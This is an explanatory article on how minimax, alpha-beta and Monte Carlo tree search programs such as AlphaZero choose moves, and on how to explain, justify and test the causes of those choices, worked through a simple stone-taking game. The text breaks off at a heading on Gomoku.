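# Explaining moves and attributing results to decisions in search-based game programs

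## How search-based game programs choose a move

Programs have played board games by looking ahead for about as long as there have been computers. Alan Turing's chess procedure of 1950 looked two moves ahead. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 combined this kind of search with a scoring rule that it tuned by playing against itself. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) traces the same combination to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

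These programs output a move and some numbers, but no reasons. A player who wants to learn from the move, or a developer who suspects a bug, has to infer the reasons from what the program computed. People tend to confuse four questions: what caused the program to choose the move, what reasons someone could give for it, whether it is sound, and how much it affected the result of the game. Each is hard to answer without knowing how the search works.

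### Positions, moves and a game small enough to solve

A position is all the information needed to determine what can happen next under the rules. In checkers, this is where the pieces stand and whose turn it is; in chess, it also includes castling rights and repetitions. A legal move leads from one position to another. In a terminal position, the game is over and the rules determine the winner. The game tree has the current position as its root and consists of all the positions reachable from it, joined by legal moves. In backgammon, the tree also includes dice rolls, which Schmid handles by treating chance as an extra player with fixed probabilities.

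Real game trees are far too large to draw, so a toy example helps. In the stone game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ferguson opens his course notes, *Game Theory*, with a 21-chip version and solves it by working backwards from the end.

With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, she loses, because any move leaves one, two or three for her opponent. With five, six or seven, she wins by taking just enough to leave four. With eight, she loses, because every move leaves five, six or seven. In general, the player to move loses exactly when the number of stones left is a multiple of four, provided her opponent plays correctly. This is because taking one to three stones from a multiple of four never leaves another multiple of four, while from any other number she can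 leave one by taking the remainder on division by four. The player who faces zero stones, also a multiple of four, has just lost. With 21 stones, the only winning move is to take one.

Two quantities describe all this. The value of a position, V, is the probability that a named player wins from it, under a stated assumption about how both sides continue. The value of a move, Q, is the same probability once that player has made the move. If both sides play perfectly, every value in the stone game is 0 or 1:

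| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for the player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning move | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none |

A move's value depends on the assumption about how play continues. With four stones left, all three moves have Q = 0 against a perfect opponent. Against an opponent who picks legal moves at random, taking one stone wins two times in three, taking two wins half the time, and taking three never wins.

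Chess and checkers also allow draws. If a draw counts as half a win, V is an expected score rather than a probability of winning, but it still ranges from 0 to 1.

### Minimax, and what happens when the search has to stop

Minimax is a general method of working backwards from the end of the game. All values here are from White's point of view. At a terminal position, V is set by the rules of the game. At other positions, V is the highest Q among the legal moves if White is to move and the lowest if Black is, since Black's gain is White's loss. At a dice roll, V is the average over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The program works back from the ends of the tree to the root and plays the move with the best Q there.

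Minimax is cautious by design because it judges each move by its worst possible outcome. In a simplified chess example from Schmid where only material counts, it chooses a move that wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies over one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen against one of them.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions (Epstein, 2022, *Playing for More than the Win*), and Go offers a player around 250 moves at each turn, so a practical program stops searching after some number of moves and estimates the true value of the position with a rule called the evaluation function. Samuel's was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how many moves each side had available. Deep Blue's had about 8,000 terms, and the program usually applied it six to eight moves ahead, and occasionally as many as twenty.

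The 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish worked in the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. Its score was a weighted sum of features that included material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. (Later versions use a neural network.) Such scores are in hundredths of a pawn, not probabilities, so they must be converted before they can be compared with a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's match against AlphaZero, Stockfish resigned after ten consecutive moves at 900 hundredths of a pawn down, while AlphaZero resigned at a win rate of 0.05.

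This kind of evaluation is reliable only when no captures or checks are pending. If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the sum shows one side a queen ahead. Stockfish handled this with a quiescence search, which plays out the pending captures and checks before applying the evaluation. That helps with exchanges, but as Epstein points out, there may still be trouble just past the point where the search stopped.

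Stopping early saves a lot of work, and alpha-beta pruning saves more without changing the answer. Suppose White has already found a move with Q = 0.60. The program turns to a second move, and the first Black reply it examines brings White down to 0.30. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 0.30 to White, and the program can skip Black's other replies. In favourable cases, according to Schmid, the number of positions visited falls to about the square root of the total, so a tree of a million positions needs only about a thousand visits. The saving depends heavily on examining good moves early, so programs first run a shallow search to order the moves. Pruning makes it harder to explain moves later, because the search establishes only that the second move is worth 0.30 or less, and the program cannot report how bad the move was without searching again.

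Chess programs also make cuts that are not safe in this sense. Null-move pruning assumes that passing would be worse than making some real move. This is usually true in chess, but it is false in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving. Zugzwang is common in the stone game. For example, a player facing four stones would do better to pass. Stockfish used simple heuristics to guess where zugzwang was unlikely, and applied the cut only there.

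A minimax search also produces a principal variation, the sequence of moves that results if both sides choose the moves the search rates best. From six stones, it might be "take two, take one, take three". The middle move is arbitrary because all three possible replies lose, and which one appears depends on the order in which the program examined them.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax with a hand-built evaluation did very well in chess and checkers, but Go resisted it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) takes another route, which Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, describe as joining the precision of tree search to the generality of random sampling. The program starts with only the root and grows its tree by repeating four steps:

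1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program follows moves down the tree it has built so far, preferring those that have done well and those it has seldom tried.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. Simulation, or play-out. From the new position it plays to the end of the game, in the plainest version with random moves for both sides.
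4. Backpropagation. It carries the result back up to the root, adding one visit to every move along the path and updating that move's average result.

Maloof's *Monte Carlo Tree Search* gives the steps in this order. Winands's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* puts the play-out before the expansion, but the difference matters little.

The stone game shows why the repetition matters. With five stones left, purely random play-outs give the player to move a win rate of about 0.67 after taking one stone and 0.50 after taking two or three. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, so random play ranks the moves correctly here but estimates their values badly. As the tree grows, selection sends more and more of the simulations through each side's better replies, so the average for taking one stone climbs towards 1 and the other two averages fall towards 0.

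In MCTS, Q is an average over everything the program tried below a move, including poor replies, and it approaches the minimax value as visits concentrate. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks, which make odd errors, because the errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest one up to the root. This plausibly explains AlphaZero's success, but averaging was no advantage in itself, since earlier chess programs built on MCTS were much weaker than those built on alpha-beta. Averaging can also hide a refutation. If one reply refutes a move and twenty others are harmless, the move will look fine until the search has visited the refutation often enough to lower the average.

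### The network and the selection rule

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, do not use random play-outs. Instead, a neural network trained on the program's games against itself takes a position and outputs a value for it, along with a prior for each move, which is the probability that the network would choose that move before any search. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the prior and the value as controls on the breadth and depth of the tree. The prior keeps most of the visits away from moves that look poor, and the value means the program does not have to play every line to the end.

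In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a search tree that stores a visit count, a total value, an average value and a prior for each move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The program stores the priors for the moves from that position and passes the value back up the path, switching between the players' perspectives at every turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.7 for one player is 0.3 for the other. The network's own scale runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and adding 1 and halving converts it to the 0-to-1 scale.

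At each position on the way down, the program picks the move with the highest total under a rule known as PUCT:

**Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)**

- Q is the average value, for the player to move, of the simulations that have gone through this move.
- P is the network's prior for the move.
- n is the number of visits the move has had.
- N is the number of visits to all the moves from this position together.
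- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets against Q.

The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. The search therefore selects moves largely by their priors at first and by Q later.

Implementations differ in ways that can change which moves the search examines. AlphaGo Zero gives an unvisited move an initial value of 0.5, the middle of the scale, as if the game were even. The program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives it 0, as if the game were lost, so in a good position an unlikely move gets its first visit later. That program also increases c slowly as the number of visits grows. Because c depends on the scale of the values, converting Q from the range −1 to +1 into the range 0 to 1, which halves the differences between moves, requires halving c to get the same search.

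To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose there are six stones, the network is poor and favours taking one stone, c is 1, and the program has made 16 visits.

| Move | P | n | Q | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Take 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Take 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The next visit goes to taking two, which is the winning move. Suppose time runs out at this moment. Most programs of this family play the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest Q, so this one would take a single stone, leave five, and lose to a good opponent. Six more visits would have given taking two the most visits, if its value had stayed high.

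Winands mentions playing the move with the highest Q as an alternative to playing the most visited move. However, a high average over very few visits is often luck, while a move collects many visits only by keeping a good total as the program repeatedly checks it against the others. The two criteria usually agree in the end because the search concentrates its visits on the root moves with the largest Q, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains. Cases where they disagree are worth examining more closely.

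AlphaZero plays the most visited move in matches, but in its training games it picks moves at random, in proportion to their visit counts. It also adds noise to the priors at the root so that unlikely moves get tried. A strange move in a training game may therefore be due only to the random choice.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from its search, which an account of the network alone would leave out. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the network without any search by playing the move with the highest prior. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program reached 5,185. On the Elo scale, a gap of 200 points corresponds to the stronger player winning about three games in four.

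### What the program can hand over

After a move, a program can typically report the move itself, its value, the principal variation and, if it uses MCTS, the visit counts. It could also output the whole search tree, but the tree would be too large for a person to read. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so in a minute AlphaZero would search nearly five million positions and Stockfish over four billion.

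For six stones, the program might recommend taking two and report a value of 1.00, an expected line of take two, take one, take three, and nearly all visits on taking two. All of this is correct, but it doesn't tell a beginner why she should take two. The value measures how strong the move is but doesn't explain why it is strong. The expected line shows one way the game could go, with an arbitrary reply by the opponent, and doesn't show what happens if the opponent takes two stones instead. The visit counts show how the search divided its effort, which depends on the priors and on c as well as on how good the moves are. A move with three visits may be terrible, or the network may just have given it a low prior.

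Moves are harder to explain in larger games. Epstein notes that Chinook, the checkers program, could report only that a better move existed. She suggests that Deep Blue might have listed its 8,000 weights and features. That list would have been complete but nearly useless. In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) call for explanations in terms that players already use, such as whether a piece is safe or which group of four discs is likely to win a game of Connect Four. They also warn that two runs of the same MCTS program on the same position may build different trees and even choose different moves, so an explanation may describe the particular run as much as the position.

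The beginner would benefit from knowing the rule that she should leave her opponent a multiple of four stones. She could use it to find her move with six stones or with 21, and to see that with 100 she is lost unless her opponent makes a mistake. The report doesn't state this rule. The rule is a good argument for the move, but it doesn't describe how the program chose it, because the program never divided anything by four.

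## Decide which question is being asked

Suppose ten stones remain in the stone game and an MCTS program takes two. "Why did it do that?" can mean several things. A developer looking for a bug wants to know what made the program output this move. A student wants an argument she can reuse in her own games. The opponent wants to know whether the move has a refutation, and a referee wants to know whether it was legal. A player reviewing the game wants to know whether the result depended on the move.

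| Question | Evidence that answers it | Answer for taking two from ten |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the program to choose the move? | The search record, the settings and the code | Taking two had the most visits |
| What can someone say in its favour? | The rules and general facts about the game | It leaves a multiple of four |
| Is it sound? | The rules and an answer to every reply | Every line ends with the program taking the last stone |
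| How much did it matter? | The values of the other moves, under a stated assumption about later play | Both other moves lose to a perfect opponent |

When a program plays its most visited move, "it had the most visits" is a correct explanation, but a developer will usually want an earlier cause. The selection rule allocated those visits based on the move's average value and its prior, and the prior came from training. All of these caused the move, and the useful one for the developer is whichever she can change.

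The multiple-of-four rule explains why a good search would settle on taking two, although the rule doesn't appear in that chain. Taking two leaves the opponent with eight stones, which is a lost position. The simulations that follow therefore tend to end well, which raises the move's average and draws more visits.

Listing every line of play is enough to check the move, without using visit counts or multiples of four. The opponent faces eight stones and takes one, two or three. The program then takes three, two or one, respectively, which leaves four, and it replies the same way on the next turn. The opponent has three choices on each of two turns, so there are nine lines, and the program takes the last stone in all of them.

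How much the move mattered depends on the opponent. Against a perfect opponent, taking one or three stones instead of two would have turned a certain win into a certain loss. Against an opponent who moves at random, it would have lowered the program's chance of winning only slightly, from 1 to 0.96 for taking one stone or 0.89 for taking three, assuming the program played its best moves afterwards.

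*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) sorts the people who might want an explanation into regular users, expert users and outsiders. These groups are a reasonable first guide to who asks which question, but the same person can ask all four questions about one move.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, have long distinguished what caused a decision from the reasons to accept it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, credit Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown with a 2014 version of this distinction, in which an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, call explanations the actual reasons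 for a decision and justifications good reasons for it. They complain that their field often presents justifications as explanations, for instance when an "explainer" has no access to the model beyond the single prediction it is supposed to explain.

The distinction goes back to expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules written by people. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, early expert systems explained their decisions by stating their rules in words. Researchers found this inadequate and began to supply arguments for the decisions as well. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, view the old method more favorably, saying that the chain of rules was often enough for a user to judge a rule-based program's conclusion. But a user who sees exactly how a machine learning model computed its answer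 still can't tell whether to believe it.

The cause of a program's choice and the argument for its move overlap more than the definitions suggest. Suppose three programs all take two stones from ten. The first divides the number of stones by four and takes as many stones as the remainder, so "it leaves a multiple of four" is both the reason for its choice and a justification. The second runs a full minimax search and takes two because every reply loses, which is the cause of the choice, an argument for the move and a proof that the move is sound. The third uses MCTS, and it is the only one in which the cause differs from the argument.

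The same statement can be offered as the cause of a program's move or as a justification for it, and the two claims need different tests. We can test a claimed cause by changing the thing it mentions and seeing whether the program still plays the move. Testing a justification means checking the argument against the rules of the game, regardless of how the program chose the move.

The cause of a move can also give some evidence that the move is good. A good search concentrates its visits on strong moves, so a student who trusts the program has reason to believe that taking two is right, as she would if a strong player had recommended it, but she still doesn't know what makes it good.

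Authors disagree about how to distinguish explanation from justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which deals with reason-giving in law, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which must also show that the decision was right. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) observes that people who ask for an explanation of a decision generally mean the reasons or justifications for it, but defines an explanation as a description of the process. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) lists Biran and McKeown among those who use the two words as synonyms, although Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Biran and McKeown for distinguishing them. The question is still debated in law, where *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

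The philosopher Zerilli proposes a kind of explanation that falls in between. He argues that an explanation in terms of intentions is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. A strong MCTS program leaves a multiple of four whenever it can, so "it is trying to leave you a multiple of four" predicts its moves even though nothing in it computes multiples. This explanation would serve the student well but would be no use to a developer who wants to know why, after only 16 visits, the program took one stone from six.

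### Bad arguments for good moves, and the reverse

Someone might tell the student that taking two from ten is right because it leaves an even number. No other move from ten does, so the reasoning leads to the winning move. But with seven stones left, she might apply the same reasoning and take one, leaving six, and lose to an opponent who takes two. Checking the original move would never expose the mistake in the explanation, because the move is correct.

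Losing moves can have more convincing arguments than this. Taking three from ten, for example, leaves seven, and the opponent can't finish the game from there. If she takes one, you take two, and if she takes two, you take one. Either way, you leave her four. All of this is true, but it omits the third reply, in which she takes three and leaves you four. The averages look good too, since this is the move that beats a random opponent 89 times in 100. An argument can't establish that a move is sound while a reply remains unanswered, however many true statements it contains.

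An explanation that people like may therefore be a poor one. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the explanation can choose one that discourages people from questioning the decision. Freiesleben and König want explanations to give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and object to explanations designed to win that trust.

Biran and McKeown wrote a program that describes the evidence behind a stock-price prediction in plain sentences, including evidence that pointed the other way and evidence that was unusually weak. They then asked 33 people with no special experience of investing whether they would buy or avoid particular stocks. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a chart, a text or both. People who saw both the chart and the text agreed with the prediction less often than those who saw the prediction alone (81% against 85%) and were right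 more often (32% against 24%). A justification should help people reject bad predictions, and this one apparently did so for some of them. But the result is weak evidence that such texts lead to good decisions, because tossing a coin would have been right half the time.

### Epstein's complaint about Chinook

In checkers, programs became much better at playing soundly than at giving reasons. Jonathan Schaeffer's team used its program Chinook to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Chinook could then play by following the proof and a database of endgames. Epstein grants that Chinook had everything it needed to play perfectly, but complains that when asked about a move outside its records, it could offer nothing beyond "there's a better move".

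A proof that a player can always get at least a draw must include a reply to every move her opponent could make, but only one adequate move of her own at each turn. It can leave out her other moves, so it may not show what is wrong with them.

Epstein points out that human masters teach differently. They show that a move is bad by describing the dangers it creates and the benefits of the alternatives. In her example, Fool's Mate, White makes two harmless-looking opening moves, and Black's queen, which started far away behind its own pawns, gives checkmate. A beginner learns that a distant piece can be a threat if it is free to move. Deep Blue, or DeepMind's later program MuZero, could report only that there are better openings.

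For some users, though, a proof is enough. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), which surveys explanations of collective decisions such as how to divide goods, says one can justify a division by showing that it is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. People can check this without knowing how the program found the division. Similarly, a proof that a checkers move holds the draw is enough for a referee or an opponent who asks only whether the move is sound.

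Epstein is right that a student needs more, because she can't consult an endgame database of 39 trillion positions during a game. But the complaint applies only if a shorter explanation exists, as it does in the stone game. Some checkers moves may work only because a long list of replies all happen to fail, and then even a human master couldn't give a better reason than the list.

### Explainable search

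In their 2020 workshop paper *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers argue that search programs should be able to explain much more than they do. They write that researchers had concentrated on explaining neural networks and had neglected the search tree, which can be hard to follow even for the search's designer.

The main example is a chess tutor. A student would learn little about the move in front of her if the tutor explained how it plays chess in general, and even less if it highlighted the upper left corner of the board as the most relevant input. She wants to know what could happen next, which continuations the program explored, and how it compared them. A program that searches has this information in its search tree, while one that plays from a trained network alone has only a preference for one move over another, with no record of where the preference came from.

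Sometimes the tree doesn't contain the reason either. Baier and Kaisers imagine a student who asks why the tutor's suggestion is so timid when she could capture the enemy queen. The capture leads to a bad exchange, but the search, guided by built-in chess knowledge, never explored it. They propose running a new search that favours the capture and showing her what goes wrong.

That would give her a good justification but not the reason for the choice, because the program hadn't examined the exchange when it chose. In a program like AlphaZero, the reason would be that the network gave the capture a very low prior. The new search might also find that the capture is good after all. Baier and Kaisers caution that even then, the original search may have used its limited time sensibly, and that people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it unfairly.

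They therefore want explanation to be a conversation in which either side may be wrong. A beginner will mostly defer to the tutor, but a grandmaster may notice something the search missed.

### Why, why not and what if

Baier and Kaisers built a first version of this conversation in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, as a set of commands for Connect Four and another board game, Breakthrough. A user can ask why the program recommends its move, why it doesn't recommend some other move, and what it would do if play went a certain way. In the stone game, each form of question has at least two correct answers:

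| Question | Answer about the search | Answer about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Why take two? | It had the most visits | It leaves a multiple of four |
| Why not take three? | It had fewer visits, because its average value fell | The opponent takes three and leaves you four |
| What if the opponent then takes one? | The search gave most of its visits there to taking three | Take three, which leaves four again |

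The wording of a question helps narrow down the comparison, though it doesn't settle which answer the person wants. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work on how people explain things to each other and found that someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened instead of some other event. A student who asks "Why not take three?" has named the other event. Baier and Kaisers treat a plain "why?", which names no alternative, as a comparison with all the other legal moves. Miller also concludes that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "taking two is worth 1.00 and taking three is worth 0.00" is unlikely to satisfy the student, even if it is accurate.

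A "what if" question can be about the program as well as the game. One of Baier and Kaisers's commands makes the program spend extra search on a move that the user names, then reports whether the recommendation has changed. This can catch cases where MCTS has given a good move few simulations because the first ones happened to go badly. Another command repeats the whole search, assuming that the opponent will always answer a particular move with a particular reply. Because both commands change the conditions of the search, they provide evidence about what the choice depended on that a user can't get just by reading the finished tree. Baier and Kaisers had the commands working when they published, but left it to later user studies to test whether the answers help anyone play better or spot the program's mistakes.

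## Read the reasons for a move from the search record

A search works by comparing moves, so its record answers "why this move and not that one?" much better than a bare "why?" If the user hasn't named a second move, the one the program rated next best will do. From there, the procedure is the same for every program:

1. Save the position, the settings and the search record, and put all the values on one scale from one player's point of view.
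2. Write out the program's best line after the move it played and its best line after the rejected move.
3. Find where the second line goes wrong, and state what happens there as a possible cause of the choice.
4. Rerun the search with that cause removed, and see whether the program still plays the same move.

The rerun is necessary because a finished tree usually contains several possible explanations for the choice, and reading the tree more closely won't distinguish between them.

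### Find where two minimax lines part

Suppose a minimax program is playing White in chess and searches five moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. It develops a knight, which it scores at 0.60, instead of capturing a pawn with the queen, which it scores at 0.30. In the best line after the capture, a black rook attacks the queen, the queen retreats, and Black takes a bishop that the queen had been guarding. The table gives invented evaluations of each position in the two lines, from White's point of view.

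| Position after | Knight line | Pawn-capture line |
|---|---|---|
| White's first move | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Black's first reply | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| White's second move | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Black's second reply | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| White's third move | 0.60 | 0.30 |

These numbers come from applying the evaluation function to each position separately. They show that the capture looks better for three moves, while White is a pawn up, and looks worse once Black takes the bishop. The searched values would show only that the capture is worse, because minimax passes the value of the last position up the line unchanged. They are 0.60 at every position in the knight line and 0.30 at every position in the capture line.

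White's third move doesn't win anything back, so the drop in evaluation lasts. If White could recapture, the evaluation would recover one move later, and the drop would only mark the middle of an exchange. The first lasting drop is therefore the one to examine. When the evaluation function is a weighted sum, subtracting one position's terms from the other's also shows how much each feature contributes to the gap. A neural network doesn't provide this breakdown, so explaining its evaluation requires other methods.

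The possible cause is now that the capture loses a bishop. We can test this by running the search again with Black forbidden to take the bishop. If the capture's value rises above 0.60 and the program plays it, the choice depended on that reply. If the value rises only to 0.40, Black has another strong reply. In that case, losing the bishop was enough to rule out the capture, but the program would have rejected it anyway.

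### Why alpha-beta often leaves only a bound

The program may never have found the line that loses the bishop. Alpha-beta pruning rejects the capture once it finds one black reply that holds White below the knight move's 0.60. Suppose the first reply it examines is a quiet pawn move that leaves White with 0.58. The search then skips the rook move and records "0.58 or less" for the capture, which is really worth 0.30.

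In that case, the program rejected the capture because of the quiet pawn move. The loss of the bishop is a much better reason to reject the capture, but it played no part in the choice.

A reader also can't rank the rejected moves by their bounds. A move marked "0.58 or less" may be worse than one marked "0.45 or less". Only the first move searched and any later move that became the new best have exact values. If the program had searched a rook move first and found it worth 0.52, that value would be exact, but every move it rejected after finding the knight move would have only an upper limit.

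The remedy is to search the rejected move on its own, with no earlier result to compare it against. Many chess programs also have a MultiPV mode, which gives a value and a line for each of several top moves but takes longer because it prunes less. The new search should go to the same depth as the original, since a deeper one may find a refutation that the program hadn't found when it chose its move.

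### Read visits, value and prior together

An MCTS program keeps an average value for every move it has tried, but some averages rest on much more evidence than others. Suppose an AlphaZero-style program has split 800 visits among three moves, with c = 1.5. The first three columns of numbers are invented, and the other two follow from the PUCT rule.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Q | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | Total |
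|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 600 | 0.52 | 0.0424 | 0.5624 |
| Y | 0.05 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.1010 | 0.5510 |
| Z | 0.35 | 180 | 0.48 | 0.0820 | 0.5620 |

The program plays X, which has the most visits. The totals only determine which move gets the next visit (X, by a small margin) and are not scores for the moves. They are nearly equal because the move with the highest total receives more visits, which shrinks its exploration term until another move catches up.

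If all the totals are about 0.56, a move's visits are roughly c · P · √N divided by (0.56 − Q), so we can separate the effect of the prior from that of the value. X has 3.3 times as many visits as Z, with a factor of 1.7 coming from its larger prior and 1.9 from its higher value. X has 30 times as many visits as Y, with a factor of 12 coming from the prior and only about 2.5 from the value. Y therefore received so few visits mainly because the network gave it a low prior.

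Some theory supports this way of reading visits. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the visit shares under PUCT track the solution of an optimization problem. In that problem, a high value increases a move's share of visits, and a penalty keeps the shares from moving too far from the prior.

We can learn very little about Y from twenty visits. A rough calculation that treats each visit as an independent win or loss gives a 95% range of 0.23 to 0.67 for Y, against 0.48 to 0.56 for X. The calculation doesn't quite fit this kind of program because its visits mostly return network evaluations, which vary less than wins and losses. The evaluations also aren't fully independent. Positions below the same move resemble each other, so if the network's evaluation of one is wrong, the rest may well be wrong too, and more visits won't average the error away.

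Selection also biases the averages. The search seldom revisits a move whose first results are poor, so a low average over a few visits is more likely to be too low than too high. The record supports the claim that the search hardly examined Y, but it doesn't establish that Y is worse than X.

The next step is to compare lines, as in minimax. Baier and Kaisers answer "why not?" by showing the expected line after the chosen move beside the expected line after the rejected one. Each line starts from the move and follows the most visited reply at each turn. Below X, this gives several moves with many visits each. Below Y, the first twenty visits are spread over the opponent's replies, so within two or three moves the expected line comes from a single simulation.

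Baier and Kaisers therefore also summarize everything the search simulated below each move. In Connect Four, their program compares how often each player completed a particular group of four discs. In Breakthrough, where a player wins by getting a piece to the far side of the board, it compares how often each piece survived and reports how strongly a piece's survival correlates with winning. A piece can have a high correlation and still be useless, because a player who is winning for some other reason tends to lose fewer pieces.

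### Rerun the search to test a cause

In the table, X has the highest prior, the highest value and the most visits, so several explanations fit. One is that X won because the network gave it the highest prior. Rerunning the search with the same budget and a prior of one third for each of the three moves would test this.

We can estimate what should happen from the PUCT rule, by assuming that each move's average stays fixed throughout the search:

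| Move | Original visits | Equal priors, same values | Equal priors, Y worth 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 | 461 | 226 |
| Y | 20 | 140 | 437 |
| Z | 180 | 199 | 137 |

If the original averages were about right, X still wins without the advantage its prior gave it, and the claim that the program chose X because of the prior is false, or at least incomplete. But if the first 20 visits were unlucky and Y is really worth 0.55, Y overtakes X, and the prior did decide the choice. Under the original priors, even if Y had averaged 0.55 throughout, it would have received only about 110 of the 800 visits, and the program would still have played X.

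The rerun should change only the priors at the root. Changing them throughout the tree would also change how both sides play later, so a different result could come from either the root priors or the later play. Equal priors don't remove all of the network's influence, because it still supplies the values. Random noise at the root should be off, and if the search is random in other ways, several runs are needed to tell the priors' effect from ordinary variation. The result holds only for about the number of visits used, since the prior matters less as the search goes on.

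The other explanation is that the program rejected Y because Y is bad. Sending more simulations through Y, with the search below it running as usual, tests this. If Y gets another 180 visits, they have to average about 0.53 for Y to match X. If Y's average stays near 0.45, that supports the original rejection, but if it climbs past 0.52, the program passed over Y for lack of evidence.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a system that uses a language model to answer questions about a search. The system first checks whether the recorded tree contains enough evidence for an answer, and expands the relevant part if it doesn't. This is a sensible safeguard for a question about Y, but the answer should keep the old and new evidence separate, because the program had only 20 simulations of Y when it chose its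 move.

### What extra statistics can add

Visits and averages don't show why a move does well. An expert can explain that in a familiar game, but *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) seeks explanations for games that nobody has studied, including newly designed and archaeological ones. The work uses Ludii, a system that can play more than 1,400 games. The paper proposes drawing explanations from statistics that common improvements to MCTS already collect, none of which require knowledge of the game.

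The Move-Average Sampling Technique (MAST) keeps an average result for each move across all simulations, regardless of position, and uses these averages to choose better moves in the play-outs. The averages also help explain a move by distinguishing one that is usually good from one that is good in the current position. The N-Gram Selection Technique (NST) does the same for short sequences of moves. For two-move sequences, it records how well the second move works as a reply to the first.

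In one of their examples, from Breakthrough, White moves a piece from E4 to D5. The table converts the scores, which run from −1 to 1, to win probabilities:

| Move | Average in this position | MAST | NST, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 to D5 (played) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| C6 to B7 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Over all positions, E4 to D5 does worse than the alternative, but it does much better as a reply to Black's last move. This suggests that the move is strong because of what Black has just done, which is useful for a student to know. The program's printed text is slightly wrong to describe the move as better than the rest by "at least 85.99%" according to NST, because 85.99% is the move's own converted score. Its lead over C6 to B7 is only about 12 points.

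Generalized Rapid Action Value Estimation (GRAVE) also collects averages across positions, but only within the part of the tree below a given position. It uses a rule of thumb called All Moves As First (AMAF), which credits a move with the result of a simulation even if the player made the move several turns later. This gives a usable estimate for a move that the search has hardly tried. GRAVE uses these estimates in selection, so they help determine the final choice, and an explanation can mention a move that would have ranked first without them.

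Score bounds record the best and worst results still possible from each position. When the two meet, the search has solved the position. A Connect Four example shows how much this can add to an average. One of the moves the program didn't play had an average of 0.60 over five visits, although the search had already proved that it lost. The move it did play averaged 0.80 over 64 visits and was a proven win. Because averages include poor replies, they can lag well behind what the search has established. (Using solved positions as proof is part of checking whether a move is sound.)

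Proof numbers estimate how much work it would take to prove that a player wins, or that she doesn't. If one proof looks far easier than the other, that is a hint about the position that may not show up in the averages. None of the six worked examples given by Kowalski and colleagues uses proof numbers, so it is still a conjecture that they are useful for explanation.

Most of the techniques that add a statistic also change how the program plays. MAST and NST alter the play-outs, and GRAVE alters which moves the search visits. Someone who switches GRAVE on to explain a puzzling move may get a different tree and a different move. Kowalski and colleagues also found it harder to produce consistent descriptions as they combined more techniques.

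The least well-supported choice among their examples comes from MiniShogi, a small version of Japanese chess. The program ran 206 simulations and chose a move with 31 visits and an average of 0.68 over another with 28 visits and an average of 0.64. Its explanation describes a slight advantage and an improvement since the previous turn. It leaves out probably the most useful fact in the record, which is that the two moves were so close that a second run could have chosen the other one.

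### The 95 better moves in Gomoku

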